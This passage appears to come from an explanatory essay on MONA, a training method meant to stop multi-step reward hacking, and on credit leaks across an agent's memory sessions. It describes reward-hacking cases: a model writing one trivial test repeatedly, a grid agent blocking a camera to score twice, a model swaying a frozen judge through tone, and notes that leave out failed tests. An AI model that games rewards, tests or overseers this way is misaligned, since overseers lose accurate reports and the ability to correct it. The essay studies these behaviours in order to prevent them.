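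In another experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. The reward for the tests measured their correctness but not their thoroughness. Ordinary training led the model to repeat one trivial test ten times and write a program that passed it without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The third environment was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box falling in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and push in a second box, but MONA did not.

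### Approval that depends on results

Credit can also reach the writer through the approval score. For the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried having a frozen model make a decision from each summary and using the result as the summary's approval score. The writer received no credit from its own later decisions, but it soon learned to influence the frozen model through tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. Developers would make the same mistake if they scored a note by giving it to a fixed reader and checking how well the next session goes.

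Replacing the result with a forecast is safer only if the forecaster judges notes as the developer would. In Farquhar and colleagues' example of a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and so drive up the approval, without anyone telling the overseer why. A value estimate that bootstraps from later sessions has the same weakness. Farquhar and colleagues generally recommend asking the overseer to predict how useful an action will be, without showing the overseer what the agent does next. The agent still has an incentive to make its action look useful to the overseer, but not to arrange later rewards.

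A middle ground between MONA and ordinary training is to train each step on the next few rewards. On the grid, longer horizons usually improved performance but also led the agent to block the camera more often. Because the windows overlap, rewards beyond a step's horizon still influence it indirectly. They train the next step's behaviour, which affects the reward that trains the current step. Farquhar and colleagues expect this coupling to be more benign than optimising directly for the distant rewards, but say that its effects are hard to predict. Separate sessions with fixed boundaries avoid this coupling.

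### What the cut costs

MONA cannot learn a good strategy from the strategy's results if the overseer doesn't recognise its value in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert players at first took for a mistake. They prove that with ideal approval MONA finds an optimal policy, and that with approval based on how well an expert would continue, it does at least as well as the expert. In practice, how much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer. Without any approval, the agent in the grid needed a longer horizon to solve the task. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose reward hacking they think developers can still detect and correct.

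The cut also does not prevent bad behaviour that is rewarded within one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Similarly, credit within a session can still reinforce a misleading note if it wins approval before the session ends.

In the preprint *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) independently re-examined the grid experiment using data released with the original code, and confirmed the published figures. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 per cent of cases, against 0 per cent for MONA's agent, which behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. The re-examination did not include a new full-scale training run or cover the two language-model tasks.

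Heath also replaced the ideal approval with classifiers that predict whether an action belongs to intended or hacking behaviour. The best run had no reward hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. These runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most agents failed the task. They had barely learned anything and so had little chance to learn to hack, which makes the absence of hacking weak evidence about learned approval. The classifiers also need examples of the hack, while MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognise it.

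### Goals the model already has

Even without leaks, a capable model may write to memory for its later sessions because it already has goals that extend to them, as in Carlsmith's gold-coin example. It might have acquired such goals in pretraining or from training on other tasks. Farquhar and colleagues similarly concede that a model trained with MONA may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged if developers give it a certain character.

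Cutting credit at the memory boundary removes the reinforcement for writing memories that influence later sessions, but the model can still write them. Krueger and colleagues likewise distinguish hiding an incentive for a behaviour from prohibiting the behaviour. With the cut, if the model discovers by accident a way to influence later sessions, its success does not reinforce it.

A habit that lowers reward within the session fades, like the note that lowers it by 0.1. Training doesn't correct a habit that leaves that reward unchanged, so a model that already leaves failed tests out of its records could continue to do so indefinitely. Removing that habit requires rewarding honest records within the session. In one grid experiment, Farquhar and colleagues began with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to behave as intended about as quickly as an agent starting from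 scratch. But the approval in that experiment came from a policy that solved the task properly, so the result depended on good approval as well as on cutting credit.

Approval can also encourage long-term goals. Carlsmith considers a company that immediately rewards a model for actions that seem likely to increase long-term profit. The model might learn to please the people who judge it, but with good enough oversight, the policy that earns the most reward could be to pursue long-term profit. Approving notes for their expected usefulness in later sessions could similarly teach a model to care about those sessions, even though its training never uses results from them.

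The bonus experiment doesn't detect goals like these, because it measures the effect of training on a model that knows nothing about the bonus. To look for them, a developer can instead freeze the weights and tell the model that a later session will benefit from a certain kind of note. If the model then writes more of these notes, the cause must be its existing goals or its willingness to follow hints, since it hasn't been trained to do so. Telling the model that its developers don't want the benefit would help distinguish the two.

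A model with a long memory could adapt without weight updates. If its files record which earlier notes led to good ratings, it can read them and write more notes of that kind. This could have much the same effect on the notes as a credit leak, though it isn't one, because training plays no part in it. Preventing it requires controlling what the memory contains, since changing how training assigns credit would make no difference.
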